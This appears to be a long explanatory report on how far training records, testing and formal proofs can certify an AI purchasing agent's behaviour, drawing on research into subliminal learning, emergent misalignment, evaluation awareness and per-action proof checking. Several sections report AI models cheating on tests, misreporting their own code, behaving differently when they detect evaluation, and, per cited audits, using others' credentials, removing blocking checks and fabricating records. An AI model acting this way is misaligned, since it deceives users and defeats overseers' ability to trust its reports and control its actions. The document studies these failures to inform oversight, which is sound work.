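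Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem about a single, sufficiently small training step, which a simplified case illustrates. Let θ be the weights that teacher and student start from, and θ + Δ the teacher's weights after it acquires the trait, where Δ is small. On any input, the teacher's output differs from the student's by about JΔ, where the matrix J describes how each output responds to each weight. A training step that reduces the squared difference moves the student's weights by ηJᵀJΔ, where η is the size of the step. The overlap (inner product) between this movement and Δ is η‖JΔ‖², which can't be negative. The student therefore moves toward the teacher, or at worst at right angles to that direction, whether the input is about owls or numbers. If the two models had started from different weights, the difference between their outputs would no longer be JΔ and the argument would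 fail. The theorem doesn't cover the many steps of real training.

If the purchasing agent's vendor trained its model on another model's bargaining transcripts, an auditor who read every transcript might find nothing wrong. A record identifying the other model, and showing that the two models shared a base model, would give the auditor a reason to investigate it. Tests of the finished agent could also uncover an inherited trait, but only if someone thought to test for it, which is unlikely when the trait has nothing to do with purchasing. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, the version of the paper published in *Nature*, concludes that safety evaluations may need to examine the origins of models and training data, and the processes used to create them, as well as behaviour.

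The effect deserves more weight if it is common outside the laboratory, which later work leaves uncertain. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) cites two studies that found it brittle. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) explains much of it through steering vectors, fixed patterns that push a model toward some concept when researchers add them to its internal activity. The student learns the teacher's pattern from its side effects on the numbers, and a different model would learn little from them. On this account, only traits that such a pattern represents well can pass to the student, and the effect fails when developers retrain all of the weights instead of a small added set. The explanation doesn't account for the full size of the effect in every setting.

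Other findings suggest that a record of origins would need to show who or what selected the training data, as well as name the teacher. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes a method in which researchers score existing data by how well it agrees with a teacher that has a particular trait, then train the student on the data they select. A vendor using this method could truthfully say that no model wrote any of its training data, and still pass on the teacher's trait. The paper also cites evidence that a trait can pass between different base models when the teacher's answers cover a broad range of subjects, so using a different base model doesn't rule out the risk.

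### Insecure code and bad advice

The misaligned teacher in one of these experiments came from earlier work by Jan Betley and colleagues, who in 2025 discovered what they called emergent misalignment and published the finding in *Nature* in January 2026. They trained GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for programming help, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw. The requests didn't ask for flawed code, and the answers didn't mention the flaws. They then asked the model about other subjects.

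Scimex's *AIs behaving badly*, a summary of the *Nature* paper, reports that the model wrote insecure code 80% of the time, as one would expect. It also gave bad answers to 20% of the unrelated questions, compared with 0% for the original model. Some answers proposed that artificial intelligence should enslave humans. The 20% comes from eight questions the researchers selected. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) points out that the rate was 6% on 48 questions they had fixed in advance.

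*Follow the Gradient* (2026) describes two controls that narrowed down the cause. Models that Betley and colleagues trained on secure code didn't show the effect, and neither did models trained on insecure code when the request explained that it was for teaching. The harmful and educational datasets contained nearly the same flawed code and differed only in the implied reason for writing it. A process claim such as "we trained the model on 6,000 examples of vulnerable code" would be true of a model trained on either.

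In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) found that training a model on wrong advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects had the same effect as training it on insecure code. Correct advice on the same subjects had no such effect, and subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than absurdly wrong advice. They also produced the effect through reinforcement learning, by rewarding the model for its own wrong answers without showing it examples of bad ones. But a model that learned to cheat on real coding tasks didn't become broadly misaligned, although it did become more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight.

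After the insecure-code training, 200 harmless examples suppressed the misalignment completely, so a training record that stopped 200 examples early would describe a model that behaves quite differently from the one on sale. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) also found that a few good examples seemed to repair a model almost at once, but much of this effect came from a difference in the length of the training answers, a detail few vendors would think to record. When the researchers evened out the lengths, they could push models back and forth between good and bad behaviour.

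### Competing explanations

Wang and colleagues think that training on bad answers strengthens something the model already contains. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates a model's internal activity into many features, to find which features had become more active. One corresponded to a "toxic persona". Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it made the misaligned models behave better. On this account, the model has learned from human writing what villains are like, and training it to give harmful answers in one narrow area makes it act like a villain in other areas too.

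*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) reports similar features in four models with public weights. Strengthening a single feature produced misaligned answers up to 62% of the time. The researchers searched a million web documents for the features' origin and kept finding stories about villains and domination.

Nadaf looked for the persona before any harmful training. In a model with 14 billion parameters, he identified a small set of internal directions that separate a reckless speaker from a cautious one, and blocked them throughout training on bad advice. Misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero, whereas blocking random directions made no difference. This is weaker evidence that the persona causes the misalignment than it appears, because the blocked model also failed to learn the bad advice, which may explain why it stayed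 well behaved.

Nadaf also repeated the comparison between insecure and educational code, with a different result. The models he trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 1.8 to 5.2% of the time, and those trained on the educational version did so 4.5 to 8.0% of the time. The educational control had defined the phenomenon in GPT-4o, but in a smaller model it made no visible difference or even had the opposite effect.

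Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, reject the persona account. They used each model's internal representations from before the harmful training to measure how close each test question was to the training data. After training, the models tended to answer closer questions worse, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset (−1 would be a perfect inverse relationship). A model that had turned into a villain, by contrast, should behave badly however far the question is from its training data. Training examples written as code also caused 52.5% less misalignment on average than examples with the same content written as advice or ordinary chat.

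Li and colleagues also tested whether a single internal direction represents misalignment in general. Models trained on medical and financial advice had similar directions, but a model trained on insecure code had a different one. Removing the insecure-code direction from the medical model made it give more misaligned answers.

Li and colleagues' distance measure comes closest to what a relying party would want, a forecast, made before training, of how the model will behave afterwards. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, likewise found that a model's internal activity before training could predict how well aligned its answers to particular questions would be afterwards. The correlation of −0.73 somewhat overstates the method's accuracy, because Li and colleagues averaged scores over groups of up to 20 questions, which smooths out individual misses,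 and reported the layer of each model that gave the best correlation. Their measure also ranks questions within one trained model, so a seller couldn't use it to estimate how often the café owner's agent will misbehave overall.

### The same recipe in eight models

In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) ran the comparison that bears most directly on process claims. They trained eight open-weight models on each of 13 datasets known to cause emergent misalignment, using the same settings throughout, and measured eight kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, discrimination and dangerous advice. For each kind, they calculated the share of the possible deterioration that took place, (r′ − r)/(1 − r), where r is the rate before training and r′ is the rate afterwards. A rise from 10% to 55%, for example, gives 0.5.

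Averaged over all the datasets, the score ranged from 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B. Larger models weren't consistently more or less susceptible. A relying party who knew the exact data and training settings, but hadn't seen results for the base model, could have expected anything from severe damage to none.

Some of this spread may have mundane causes. Ministral also lost almost seven percentage points on tests of ability, so part of its decline may reflect reduced ability. The training method, which adjusts a small set of added weights, left much of Qwen3.8-27B's unusual architecture untouched. Each combination of model and dataset got only one training run, so nobody knows how much the scores would vary between runs. These explanations don't make it easier to predict behavior from a training record, because the person reading the record would need to know how to interpret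 details such as architecture and training method.

The form of the misbehaviour varied too. Domingues and colleagues compared pairs of trained models that had scored exactly the same on Betley's eight questions. In 68% of these pairs, the two models differed by more than 0.20 on at least one kind of behaviour, most often deception. Models trained on the insecure-code dataset averaged zero on the eight questions but became noticeably more discriminatory. A rise in deception matters more than a rise in abusive language to someone about to negotiate with an agent, and a single misalignment rate could hide which had occurred.

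Domingues and colleagues regard the cause of emergent misalignment as an open question. Competing explanations attribute it to a persona, to the intent that the data implies, or to the training process itself. Researchers have tested these explanations on different models and data, so the results don't settle which is right.

Suppose the vendor discloses that it trained the purchasing agent on transcripts in which skilled buyers lied about their budgets. The seller would have good reason to worry that the agent might not only lie about its budget but also promise payments it won't make, or dispute a deal after accepting it. She couldn't tell how likely any of this is, because the same transcripts might have made one base model untrustworthy and left another unchanged. Someone would have to test the finished agent to find out which had happened here.

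## How much can testing certify about an agent's behaviour?

Suppose a laboratory puts the purchasing agent through 1,000 simulated negotiations, and the agent never exceeds its 5,000 euro limit. The vendor wants a certificate stating that the agent overspends in fewer than 1 in 1,000 purchases. The laboratory shouldn't sign it, because an agent with a 2 in 1,000 chance of overspending on each purchase would pass the same test about 14% of the time.

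### What a clean test supports

If the agent fails with probability p in each trial, and the trials are independent, it gets through n trials without a failure with probability (1 − p)^n. The laboratory wants to know how large p could be before a clean result becomes unlikely, and statisticians usually draw that line at 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so np ≈ −ln 0.05 ≈ 3. The 95% upper limit on the failure rate after n clean trials is therefore about 3/n, or 3 in 1,000 after 1,000 trials. Supporting the vendor's claim would take about 3,000 clean purchases, and supporting a claim of "at most 1 in 10,000" would take about 30,000.

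A few failures in testing raise the upper bound on the agent's true failure rate. If the agent exceeds its spending limit in 3 of 1,000 test purchases, its true failure rate could be almost 8 in 1,000.

The 95% is a property of the test. An agent whose failure rate is above the limit would complete it without a failure less than 5% of the time. A vendor can exploit this by testing many agents. If it runs a 3,000-purchase test on 20 agents that each overspend on average once in 1,000 purchases, it can expect about one to pass. A certificate is therefore weaker evidence if it doesn't state how many attempts the vendor made.

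A certificate also has to state whether its failure rate is per action or per task. An agent may take 200 actions to complete one purchase, such as opening listings, sending messages and comparing prices. If each action fails independently with probability p, the probability of at least one failure in n actions is 1 − (1 − p)^n. A rate of 1 failure in 10,000 actions therefore means that about 2% of purchases fail. Reducing this to 1 purchase in 1,000 would require a rate of 1 in 200,000 actions, which takes 600,000 actions without a failure to support. Testing 3,000 complete purchases of 200 actions each would take the same amount of work, and the laboratory wouldn't have to assume that the actions within a purchase are independent.

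### The limits that software engineers found in 1993

Two papers from 1993 applied this kind of reasoning to aircraft and other systems where failure can kill people. A common requirement for airliners is fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) calculated that if a system has run for t₀ hours without failing, an observer with no prior opinion should give it a probability of t₀/(t₀ + t) of running for another t hours without failing. The observer would therefore have to watch a billion hours of failure-free operation to give the system an even chance of completing another billion.

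Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, calculated how long testing would take to show that a system's probability of failing during a ten-hour mission is no higher than one in a billion. Testing one copy would take more than a million years, and testing 10,000 copies in parallel would take 114 years. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronic systems, recommends statistical testing but acknowledges how hard it is to demonstrate ultra-high reliability that way.

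A purchasing agent doesn't need to be as reliable as an autopilot, and it is easier to test. Butler and Finelli found an exception for systems that receive inputs rarely but can be tested quickly. If a system handles one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, testing it to even their one-in-a-billion target takes only 16 days. The café owner's agent might make one purchase a week, and a laboratory can run thousands of negotiations at once, so the main limit on running 30,000 trials is money.

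Judging the results may take more work than producing them. Butler and Finelli point out that testers must also determine whether each answer was correct. A program can compare a payment with 5,000 euros, but deciding whether the agent revealed its maximum price is harder, because "my client could go a little above 4,000" reveals a lot about the maximum without stating it.

Littlewood and Strigini also considered whether a careful development process could make up for a short test. If all n earlier products of a method succeeded, and the observer began with no opinion of the method, the expected chance that the next one succeeds is (n + 1)/(n + 2). Eight successes out of eight give 90%. Even this modest figure assumes that the new product resembles the old ones, and they knew of no way to measure this resemblance for software. A good record combined with a clean test justifies more confidence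 than either alone, but they didn't expect a dramatic improvement. The record deserves even less weight for agents, given how differently eight base models responded to the same training data in experiments by Domingues and colleagues.

Repairing each failure as it appears improves reliability less and less. In one military command system that Littlewood and Strigini examined, raising the average time between failures less than fourfold took almost twelve times as much testing, because testers tend to find the frequent faults first. A repair can also introduce a new fault, and only another long run without failures would rule that out. If the vendor adds a sentence to the prompt after the agent overspends on a purchase, the clean trials from before the change were tests of a different agent.

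### Forecasting failures that nobody has seen

The analysis so far treats each trial as a yes-or-no event. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, instead send the same query to a model many times and measure how often it produces the unwanted behaviour. They call this the query's elicitation probability. A seller's message that extracts the café owner's maximum price once in 1,000 attempts will probably look harmless in a test that sends it once, but repeated sampling can reveal that it sometimes works.

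Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that only 1 in n queries reaches or exceeds. Jones and colleagues found that −log Q(n) tends to follow a power law, so each tenfold increase in n multiplies −log Q(n) by the same factor. They fit the trend to the ten highest-scoring queries in the test. Suppose the laboratory finds that 1 in 100 messages has at least a 10⁻³ probability of extracting the price, and 1 in 1,000 has at least a 10⁻² probability. The exponent has shrunk by a third. If it shrinks by a third with each further tenfold increase, the probability rises to 10^−1.33, or about 5%, for the worst message in 10,000, and to 10^−0.89, or about 13%, for the worst in 100,000. The vendor would learn from this forecast that a seller who can try enough messages is likely to find one that works fairly often.

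They tried the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. They also generated 100,000 system prompts for assistants in fields such as sales and medicine, and forecast the probability that the model, given the worst prompt, would choose a power-seeking or otherwise misaligned answer to a multiple-choice question. The average error was 5 percentage points, compared with 12 for a simpler method.

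This improves on counting failures because it can forecast a behaviour that hasn't yet appeared, but it lacks the guarantee that comes with 3/n. In the misuse experiments, the method underestimated the risk in about a third of cases, and a forecast from ten queries can change considerably with a different test set. Most of those experiments also measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence or keyword, which is much easier than judging complete answers. In 75% of cases with complete answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku, Jones and colleagues correctly predicted when the worst query would succeed more than half the time.

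They also assumed that test queries and later queries come from the same source, and that attackers don't adapt to what they learn. The 3/n limit depends on similar assumptions, which don't hold for the purchasing agent.

### Thirty thousand trials that count as three hundred

A laboratory rarely writes 30,000 different negotiations, so it may write 300 and run each one 100 times. If the agent's success depends entirely on the scenario, the repeats add no information, and the limit is 3/300, or 1%. Usually success depends only partly on the scenario. Survey statisticians estimate the effective number of trials as n/(1 + (m − 1)ρ), where n is the total number of runs, m is the number of runs per scenario, and ρ measures how similar the outcomes within a scenario are, from 0 to 1. With m at 100 and ρ at 0.1, the 30,000 trials count as about 2,750 independent ones, and the limit rises from 1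 in 10,000 to about 1 in 900. A laboratory that saw no failures has to guess ρ because it can't estimate it from its results.

Two agents can also fail on the same case. Suppose the vendor has a second agent approve every payment, and each agent misses an excessive payment once in 1,000 times. The chance that both miss the same one is one in a million only if they fail independently. Littlewood and Strigini describe experiments in which separate teams wrote versions of the same program. Using several versions improved reliability, but by much less than independence would imply. Teams made similar mistakes, and some inputs were difficult for every version. The same sentence in a contract could easily confuse two language models trained on much the same text.

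A test also has to resemble real use. Littlewood and Strigini stress that a reliability figure belongs to a product in a particular environment, and that they knew of no way to convert it to another environment. Suppose an agent overspends once in 10,000 ordinary purchases but once in 20 when the seller quotes in a foreign currency. If 1% of real purchases involve a foreign currency and the test included none, the agent will overspend in about 6 of every 10,000 real purchases, and more trials of the same kind would never reveal this.

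Sellers make the problem worse because they look for messages that work and reuse them, rather than drawing at random from the laboratory's collection. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often*, which relays a TechCrunch report, gives results from Gray Swan, a startup whose tests of models include hidden malicious instructions. Across 15 kinds of attack, the probability of compromise was 94.3% for the most vulnerable model, Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, and 2.3% for the best, Gemini 4 Argon. Even 2.3% isn't very reassuring if a seller can keep trying, because an attack with that success rate has an even chance of working at least once in 30 independent attempts.

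A certificate can still be useful for hostile sellers if it describes the attack tested, for instance "no price revealed in 3,000 negotiations against sellers limited to 20 messages each". The result applies to sellers like those the laboratory simulated, but not to more inventive ones.

### The test's faults pass to the certificate

Even a representative sample gives the wrong rate if the test counts the wrong thing. If the laboratory flags only single payments above 5,000 euros, an agent that pays 5,400 euros in two instalments would pass. If the scoring program misses half of all failures, 30,000 trials with no recorded failures support only the claim that the failure rate is below 1 in 5,000.

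Language models also exploit such gaps. In reward hacking, a model gets a high score without doing the task the test is meant to measure. UA.News reports that Gray Swan tested models for this across 25 scenarios and found rates from 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash, with Claude Opus 5.5 at 4.1%. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, by the pseudonymous researcher peralice (2026), measured cheating with a different benchmark, still in development, and reported about 30% for Opus 5.5. Both figures could be correct, because the two tests offer different opportunities to cheat and may define cheating differently. But if a seller's certificate said only "cheats in 4.1% of tasks", another competent tester might report a rate seven times higher.

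Scoring can go wrong even when a person reads the results. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of peralice's trials. After skimming the trials that the automatic graders had marked as cheating, peralice at first thought the graders were wrong, because the model's account of its solutions sounded honest. On a closer look, peralice found that the model had misreported numbers in its own code, in ways that changed what the solution did. A laboratory that relied on the purchasing agent's own summary of each negotiation could make the same error.

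### Models that recognise a test

Language models can detect when they are being tested, much as Volkswagen's diesel cars detected emissions tests, but no one programmed the models to do it. Researchers call this ability evaluation awareness and measure it in several ways.

One way to find out whether models can tell tests from real use is to ask them. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models 746 transcripts, some from tests and some from real use. They asked each model up to five questions about every transcript, such as whether the requester seemed to need the answer or to be assessing the model. They scored the answers by AUROC, the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen test transcript as more likely to be a test than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and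 the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than its predecessors.

These scores depend on details that have little to do with awareness. Every judge rated transcripts of real use from Claude models as more genuine than those from GPT or Gemini models, so the choice of transcripts could change which judge ranked highest. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues correct for this. They regard their results as an upper bound on what a model would notice without being asked, provided the model answers honestly, but nobody has established that it does.

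Testers can also read the reasoning that a model writes before it acts and count how often it mentions being tested. This count is a lower bound on how often the model recognises a test, because it can do so without writing it down. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, its published report on the model's abilities and risks, recorded a rise in such remarks from 20% to 80% during training. Such remarks were significantly more common in the more recent Sonnet 5 than in earlier models, according to Anthropic's system card, and in June 2026 Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 often recognised tests but didn't always put this into words.

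Even when a model doesn't say that it recognises a test, the recognition shows up in its internal activity. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), simple classifiers trained on the activity of six models could tell test prompts from real ones with an AUROC above 0.7 in every model. For its newer Mythos 5.2, Anthropic had an investigator with such tools examine audit transcripts, and a judge score whether the model had treated the situation as a test and let that shape a substantive choice. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) reports that it had done so in 43% of transcripts, compared with 32 to 36% for three earlier models. But cheema objects that the card contains little about how those choices differed from what the model would otherwise have done. Without that information, a reader can't tell whether the audit made Mythos 5.2 look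 better or worse than it is.

### Recognising a test and behaving differently

A 2025 study by OpenAI and Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, found that recognising a test can itself make models less deceptive. The researchers trained models including o3 and o4-mini to reason about written rules before acting. The Decoder's *Study cautions that monitoring chains of thought soon may no longer ensure* reports that deceptive behaviour fell from around 13% to 0.4%. But the models often remarked that they were being tested, so some of the improvement may disappear in real use.

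*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026), a later study at OpenAI, found a gap in the opposite direction. It compared how six models handled warnings and restrictions in a safety test and in comparable real situations, taken from anonymised records of Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. All six did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). The models mentioned being tested in 57 to 84% of the test cases and 5 to 24% of the real ones.

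The models' success depended on which test they thought they were taking. They succeeded 61.3% of the time when they correctly inferred that the test was about respecting warnings, but only 22.8% of the time when they thought it was about resisting planted instructions, which would make ignoring the warning seem correct. These are correlations, but Hsu and Arnesen also ran an experiment. Telling a model that it was being tested made no significant difference, whereas telling it the right purpose substantially raised its success rate and telling it the wrong one substantially lowered it. The test cases matched the real ones only approximately, so the size of the gap is less certain than its direction.

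The purchasing agent could be misled in the same way. If it notices that the seller is simulated and assumes the laboratory is counting the deals it closes, it may overspend in the test but never with a real seller. If it guesses that the test is about the spending limit, it may be more careful than usual, and the certificate will then overstate how reliably it stays within that limit.

Models also differ in how they react to being told that they are being tested. In one task that invited cheating, peralice added a line stating that the environment belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. Fable 5.2's cheating rate dropped from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's barely changed, from 57% to 53%. This result is tentative and comes from a single task. It may not conflict with Hsu and Arnesen's result, since telling a model that its behaviour is being measured may also suggest the purpose of the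 test.

Other work has found weaker effects. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study in which models' remarks about being tested made little difference to what they did, and another which found that recognising a test and acting on that recognition are separate abilities. So a high awareness score doesn't prove that a test result is wrong, but it does leave an error of unknown size and direction that more trials won't shrink. Suppose the purchasing agent recognises 80% of 30,000 trials as tests and behaves perfectly in those. Only the other 6,000 would be evidence of how it behaves with real sellers, and the limit would be 1 in 2,000 instead of 1 in 10,000.

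*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* mentions an outside organisation that declined to issue an assessment of a model's alignment because the model appeared to recognise that it was being evaluated.

### What testers have tried

Even more realistic tests can contain signs of how they were made. Testers can have the new model continue real conversations, but the material keeps traces of its origin. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues replaced up to the last nine messages of real conversations with newly generated ones, and the judges' scores still depended on which model had written the original. Simulated tools can also reveal a test. According to Infobae's summary of OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026), a model may detect inconsistencies in what the tools return even when the conversation is real, and a setting realistic enough for one generation of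 models may seem artificial to the next. To test the purchasing agent, a laboratory would have to maintain and keep improving convincing marketplaces, shipping quotes and payment pages.

Researchers can instead suppress the model's recognition of the test. They identify internal patterns associated with being tested, weaken them, and repeat the test. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* describes the clearest success. Researchers trained a model to behave differently when it recognised a test, so they already knew what the hidden behaviour was. They then adjusted the model's internal activity so that it behaved during the test as it did with real users.

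Results for commercial models are harder to interpret. When Anthropic suppressed these patterns in Claude Opus 4.6, the model cooperated somewhat more with misuse and with harmful system prompts, but other results changed little. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, quotes two possible explanations from Anthropic. The model may be less safe in real use than in tests, or it may recognise misuse partly by suspecting a test, in which case it would be suspicious of real misuse too. The suppression also reduced what the model wrote about being tested more than it reduced unspoken awareness. *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of the Mythos Preview system card, reports a similar pattern, but Mythos Preview under suppression still behaved better than Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 did without suppression. Recognition of tests therefore can't account for all of Mythos Preview's advantage over those models.

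This method requires access to the model's internals, which a developer has but the seller of the espresso machine doesn't. An independent laboratory could use the method only if the developer gave it access or had published the weights.

OpenAI also gives other agents a large computing budget to search for failures. Infobae reports that these audits found models using other people's credentials to finish a task, removing checks that blocked them, and fabricating records without telling the user. Such an audit doesn't yield a failure rate, because the auditor deliberately looks for the worst cases. If it finds nothing, the strength of that evidence depends on how well it searched.

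Records of real use avoid the question of realism. The 3/n limit can apply to them as it does to laboratory trials. If the café owner's vendor can show 30,000 real purchases with no overspending, made by agents with the same configuration that dealt with many different sellers, the seller has better evidence than any simulation provides. Hsu and Arnesen could detect the gap between test and use only because OpenAI had such records. But these records are available only after the agent has been released, and they belong to the operator or developer, who may not want to share them and whose customers may object.

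Some failures also don't show up in usage records. A purchase that goes over budget appears on a bank statement, but a café owner whose agent let slip her maximum price sees only that she paid 4,200 euros for the machine.

None of these methods can prove that an agent will never do something. Cryptographers have shown that someone who trains a model could, in theory, implant behaviour that no feasible amount of testing would find. To certify that the purchasing agent cannot overspend, an issuer would need a mathematical proof, either about the agent itself or about something that checks its payments.

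## Can good behaviour be proved, for the whole agent or for each action?

Successful test purchases can't guarantee that the café owner's agent will handle the next one the same way. A proof covers every case that meets its conditions, including untested ones. Some researchers try to prove how a neural network behaves. Others leave the network unexamined and require a proof, or signed evidence, for each action before it takes effect. Checking each action is far more practical for a spending limit.

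### What a proof about a network covers

Formally verifying a neural network means proving that every input in a stated set leads to an acceptable output. A common property to verify is local robustness, which means that the network gives the same answer for every input within a stated distance of a given one.

Suppose the purchasing agent's software includes a tiny network that judges whether a listing is genuine. Its inputs are the seller's rating r and the discount d, both on a scale from 0 to 1. It computes

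h₁ = max(0, r − d)

h₂ = max(0, r + d − 0.7)

y = h₁ − h₂

and accepts the listing if y is positive. For a listing with r = 0.6 and d = 0.2, y is 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3, so the network accepts it. Would it still do so if each input changed by up to 0.1? Trying examples can't settle this, because there are infinitely many.

A verifier works with ranges instead. Here r lies between 0.5 and 0.7 and d between 0.1 and 0.3, so h₁ is at least 0.2 and h₂ is at most 0.3. That gives y ≥ −0.1, which doesn't prove that y is positive. The bound is too low because it combines the lowest h₁, which needs r = 0.5, with the highest h₂, which needs r = 0.7. The verifier therefore treats h₂ = 0 and h₂ > 0 as separate cases. When h₂ is zero, y equals r − d, which is at least 0.2. When h₂ is positive, r cancels out and y equals 0.7 − 2d, which is at least 0.1. Since y is positive in both cases, the network accepts every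 listing in the range.

The proof doesn't cover a listing with a discount of 0.4, and it doesn't show that accepting is the right answer. If the original listing is a scam, the proof shows that the network will also accept every similar scam.

### How large a network the tools can handle

Each unit that might be on or off can double the number of cases, so 20 such units could produce over a million cases. Good tools compute tighter bounds to avoid most of these splits, but large networks are still hard to check.

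*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes the latest contest between these tools. A tool earned 10 points for proving a property or finding a valid counterexample, and lost 150 for a wrong answer. The networks ranged from about 100 parameters to 138 million. The largest was an image classifier, and some of its tasks allowed only a single pixel to change. Transformers, the type of network behind language models, are harder to verify. The transformer benchmark used two small image classifiers with 68,000 to 76,000 parameters.

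The organisers gave the tools networks of these sizes, but a tool may fail on any of them. One of the contest's benchmarks includes figures for what a tool could prove. Its networks classify small photographs, and their developer trained them to make such proofs possible. One network classified 83.5% of the test images correctly. The tool that later won the contest proved, for 66.0% of the test images, that the network's answer would stay right if every pixel value changed by up to 2/255. A network trained to withstand changes of up to 8/255 classified 57.2% of the images correctly, and the tool could certify 35.5%. On a wider network, the tool ran out of time on 14% of the images, even with 1,000 seconds for each.

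Some proofs cover more than the inputs close to a single example. The contest included networks that advise aircraft how to avoid collisions, with 300 units and five inputs, and networks for control tasks, with 1,000 to 4,000 parameters, that have to meet a safety condition in every state within stated bounds. These properties come close to good behaviour, but proving them is feasible because a few physical quantities describe the whole situation. The language model in which Nadaf looked for a reckless persona has 14 billion parameters, about a hundred times as many as the largest network in the contest.

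### Why "does not deceive" is hard to state

A verifier needs a property it can express in numbers, so a larger computer wouldn't be enough to prove that the purchasing agent is honest.

One of the two classifiers in the contest's text benchmark judges whether a user is asking a chatbot if it is human. A language model turns each question into 30 numbers, which are treated as a point in space. The benchmark's designers generated misspelt and reworded versions of the question and took the smallest box containing all their points. A verifier then tries to prove that the classifier gives the right answer everywhere in that box. A proof would cover the classifier, which has 4,000 parameters, but not the language model that produced the numbers or the chatbot that has to answer truthfully. A new wording may also fall outside the box.

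"Does not deceive" has no comparable formal definition. Suppose the purchasing agent writes, "My client can't go above 4,000 euros." The same words are true if her maximum is 4,000 and false if it is 4,200. Whether they deceive the seller also depends on what the agent has learned about her budget and what the seller will conclude. A formal definition would have to identify beliefs and intentions in the network's internal activity and apply to every possible conversation. A designer could formalise a narrower rule, such as "never states a false maximum", but an agent can mislead a seller without stating any maximum.

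### Guaranteed Safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024) proposes a broader programme that combines a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. The world model is a mathematical description of how an AI system's actions affect its surroundings. The specification defines which effects are acceptable, and the verifier checks a proof that the system meets the specification, assuming the world model is right. For the purchasing agent, the world model might describe how payments, fees and refunds change a bank balance, and the specification might require that total spending never exceed 5,000 euros.

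One objection is that the world model may be wrong. Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Contracts*, cite Brian Cantwell Smith's 1985 point that a proof relates a system to a model of it, but can't relate the model to the world. They also cite research that traced failures in formally verified software to faulty specifications and to interactions with unverified components. A bank balance is easy to model, but nobody has a reliable mathematical model of how a stranger will respond to an offer.

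The specification can be exploited too. People rarely write down everything they care about, so an agent that optimises within the written rules will tend to find actions that the rules allow but the people who wrote them don't want.

Dalrymple and colleagues concede part of the first objection by making the guarantee relative to the world model. Ciliberto and his co-authors, who present their own system as a development of the programme, respond by modelling only the quantities that an agreement needs, such as money committed and documents disclosed, and leaving out the agent's reasoning. Their model may include outcomes that never happen, as long as it includes every outcome that does. For example, a payment model could allow for the bank adding any fee from 0 to 3%, without predicting the exact fee. This is a good answer for payments, but it doesn't help with harms that nobody can express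 in such quantities.

Proofs have become easier to produce. Language models now find formal proofs in large numbers, and two months' work with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, produced the verification tool that came second in the 2026 contest. But making proofs easier to produce doesn't make the world model more accurate or the specification more complete.

### A proof with every tool call

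Proof-Carrying Contracts require a proof for each action instead of one for the whole agent. The procedure has five steps.

1. The parties sign a contract in a formal language. It contains clauses that must hold at every moment, a goal that triggers payment, and a model of everything that could happen when the agent uses each tool.
2. The agent runs inside the Airlock, a sandbox whose software both parties check by remote attestation. The agent can affect the outside world only through the contract's tools.
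3. To use a tool, the agent submits the call together with a proof written in Lean, a language for mathematics that a computer can check.
4. The Airlock works out what the proof must establish: from every situation that fits what the agent can see and satisfies the clauses, the call leads only to situations that satisfy them too.
5. A small program checks the proof. If the proof is valid, the Airlock carries out the call. Otherwise nothing happens, and the agent gets an error message and can try again.

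Let C(s) mean that situation s satisfies the clauses, and D(s, s′) that the call could produce situation s′ from s. The agent has to prove that C(s) and D(s, s′) together imply C(s′) for every s it can't rule out. The situations s′ include those that arise while the call is still running, such as when a payment is in transit. The model must also allow at least one outcome. Otherwise, the agent could request a call that the model doesn't cover, and the proof would succeed trivially because there would be no outcomes to check.

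Under this arrangement, the agent has to find the proof, which can be much harder than checking it. The contract can set a total budget and let the agent decide how to divide it, rather than include a rule for every permitted action.

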